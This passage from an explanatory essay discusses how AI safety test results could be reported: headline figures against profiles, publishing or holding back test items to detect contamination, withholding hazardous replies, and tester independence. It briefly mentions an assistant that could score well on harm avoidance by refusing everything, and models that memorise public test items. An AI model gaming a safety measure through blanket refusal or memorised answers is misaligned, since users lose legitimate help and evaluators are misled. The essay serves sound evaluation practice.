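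The account is otherwise good. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses of its test, so outsiders can recalculate the score and debate it.

### A headline or a profile

The Princeton researchers argue that a single accuracy figure omits the information a buyer needs most. Suppose two booking agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails on the same tenth, such as group bookings, and the other fails unpredictably. The buyer can have a person handle group bookings if they use the first agent, but can't tell in advance which tasks to reassign if they use the second. An agent with 90% accuracy may also be good enough to assist staff but far from good enough to work alone.

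Those are strong reasons for a profile, but somebody will still quote a single number from it. If the report has no headline figure, a salesperson will choose the most flattering number and a critic the worst. Some readers also need a single answer. Trenta recommends a quality score for industry and users, but treats a pass or fail as enough for checking whether a product meets a technical requirement.

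The company could choose its headline measure before the test and always print the other measure next to it, as in "3% harmful replies, 9% needless refusals, 400 requests each". That is hardly longer than "97% safe", and readers could see if an assistant avoided harmful replies by refusing everything. The severity grades and the results for each kind of request can go on the next page.

### Publishing the test items

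If the company publishes its 800 requests, anybody can check whether they are realistic, repeat the test, and find mistakes that could affect the results. The Princeton researchers found that wrong answer keys in a customer-service benchmark made agents look overconfident, because an agent that was sure of a correct answer got no credit for it. When they removed the tasks with known errors, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

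But published requests can end up in the training data of later models. Because of this *contamination*, a good score may reflect memorization. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, and that holding the DualChem data back was key to trusting its results. NIST also withholds test data in a programme that began in July. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, developers submit models, and NIST runs them on datasets the developers can't see, with common metrics and scoring. The first tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

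The AAIMES Network proposes to publish some of the items and keep the rest private. The private items then serve as a control. Suppose the company publishes 300 of its harmful requests and keeps 100 private, and its next version gives 3 harmful replies to the public requests (1%) and 4 to the private ones (4%). With a private set this small, the difference is only weak evidence of contamination, meaning that the new version has learned the public requests. If the true rate were the same for both sets, at least four of the seven harmful replies would still be to private requests about 7% of the time.

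The AAIMES Network favours withholding a large proportion of items because developers can use published ones to generate similar items for training. Evaluators are still debating how much to withhold.

Readers can have some of the benefits of publication without seeing the requests. The company could number its requests and publish only the labels, for instance that request 217 drew a harmful reply. If the rival took the same private test, readers could calculate the narrower interval for the difference, and the requests would stay out of training data. Readers couldn't judge whether the requests were sensible, so the company would need somebody independent to read the private set and vouch for it.

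### Withholding hazardous detail

Some of the company's records are dangerous in themselves. Its 12 harmful replies contain correct steps towards injuring people, and the story requests show how to get them. The AAIMES Network recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to withhold such material from the public. Different audiences could get different versions:

| Audience | What the company could share |
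|---|---|
| The public | The form, how testers wrote and checked the requests, and a few harmless examples in the same style |
| Government institutes and other trusted bodies | The requests and replies, under agreed controls |
| The model's developer | The requests and replies, with the weaknesses they exploit |

The objection is that this weakens the public report where the stakes are highest. The public can check a claim about rude jokes but has to take one about nerve agents on trust. A company can also call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing. Readers have already faced a version of this problem with Anthropic's research acceleration, where METR relied on confidential evidence that Anthropic later redacted.

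A company can't reasonably publish working instructions for causing harm just to prove that its assistant produced them. A better safeguard is to list what it withheld, give the reason for each item, and name a body that has seen all of it. For example, the company could write, "We withheld 12 replies because they contain correct instructions; a government institute has read them and agrees with the labels." This doesn't help an attacker, and it makes it much harder for the company to hide other replies.

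### Who ran the test

A developer's score on a safety benchmark is "a claim, not an audited fact", according to a guide by Evaluation Cards, a project that collects test results for thousands of models and shows the quality of the evidence behind them. Developers choose which tests to run and which results to publish, and they benefit when the results look good. The guide advises policymakers that documentation and independence usually matter more than the headline score.

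Developers also have advantages as testers. They know the model best, they can test it throughout training, and they can switch off its safeguards. Outside testers often get only a few days with the model. An independent team with too few resources may fail to draw out a dangerous ability and then wrongly report that the model lacks it.

Governments can get better access. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which keeps dangerous details secret but may leave the public with little more than an assurance that competent people tested the models.

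A tester that is independent of the developer can still have interests of its own. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the duties of the renamed centre. The centre evaluates American and foreign systems and also works to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". Its measurements may be sound, but a reader of its assessment of a Chinese model would want to know about the second duty. The AAIMES Network wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. It would also be useful for evaluators to disclose who paid for the test, who could veto the text, and what else they are trying to achieve.

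Readers learn the most when both the company and an outside laboratory publish their results. Suppose the company reports 12 harmful replies and the laboratory reports 21 from the same 400 requests. Readers given only percentages would have to decide whom to trust. If both sides fill in the form, someone can compare the rows, see that the laboratory used a different judge, and have a chemist read the replies on which the two judges disagreed.
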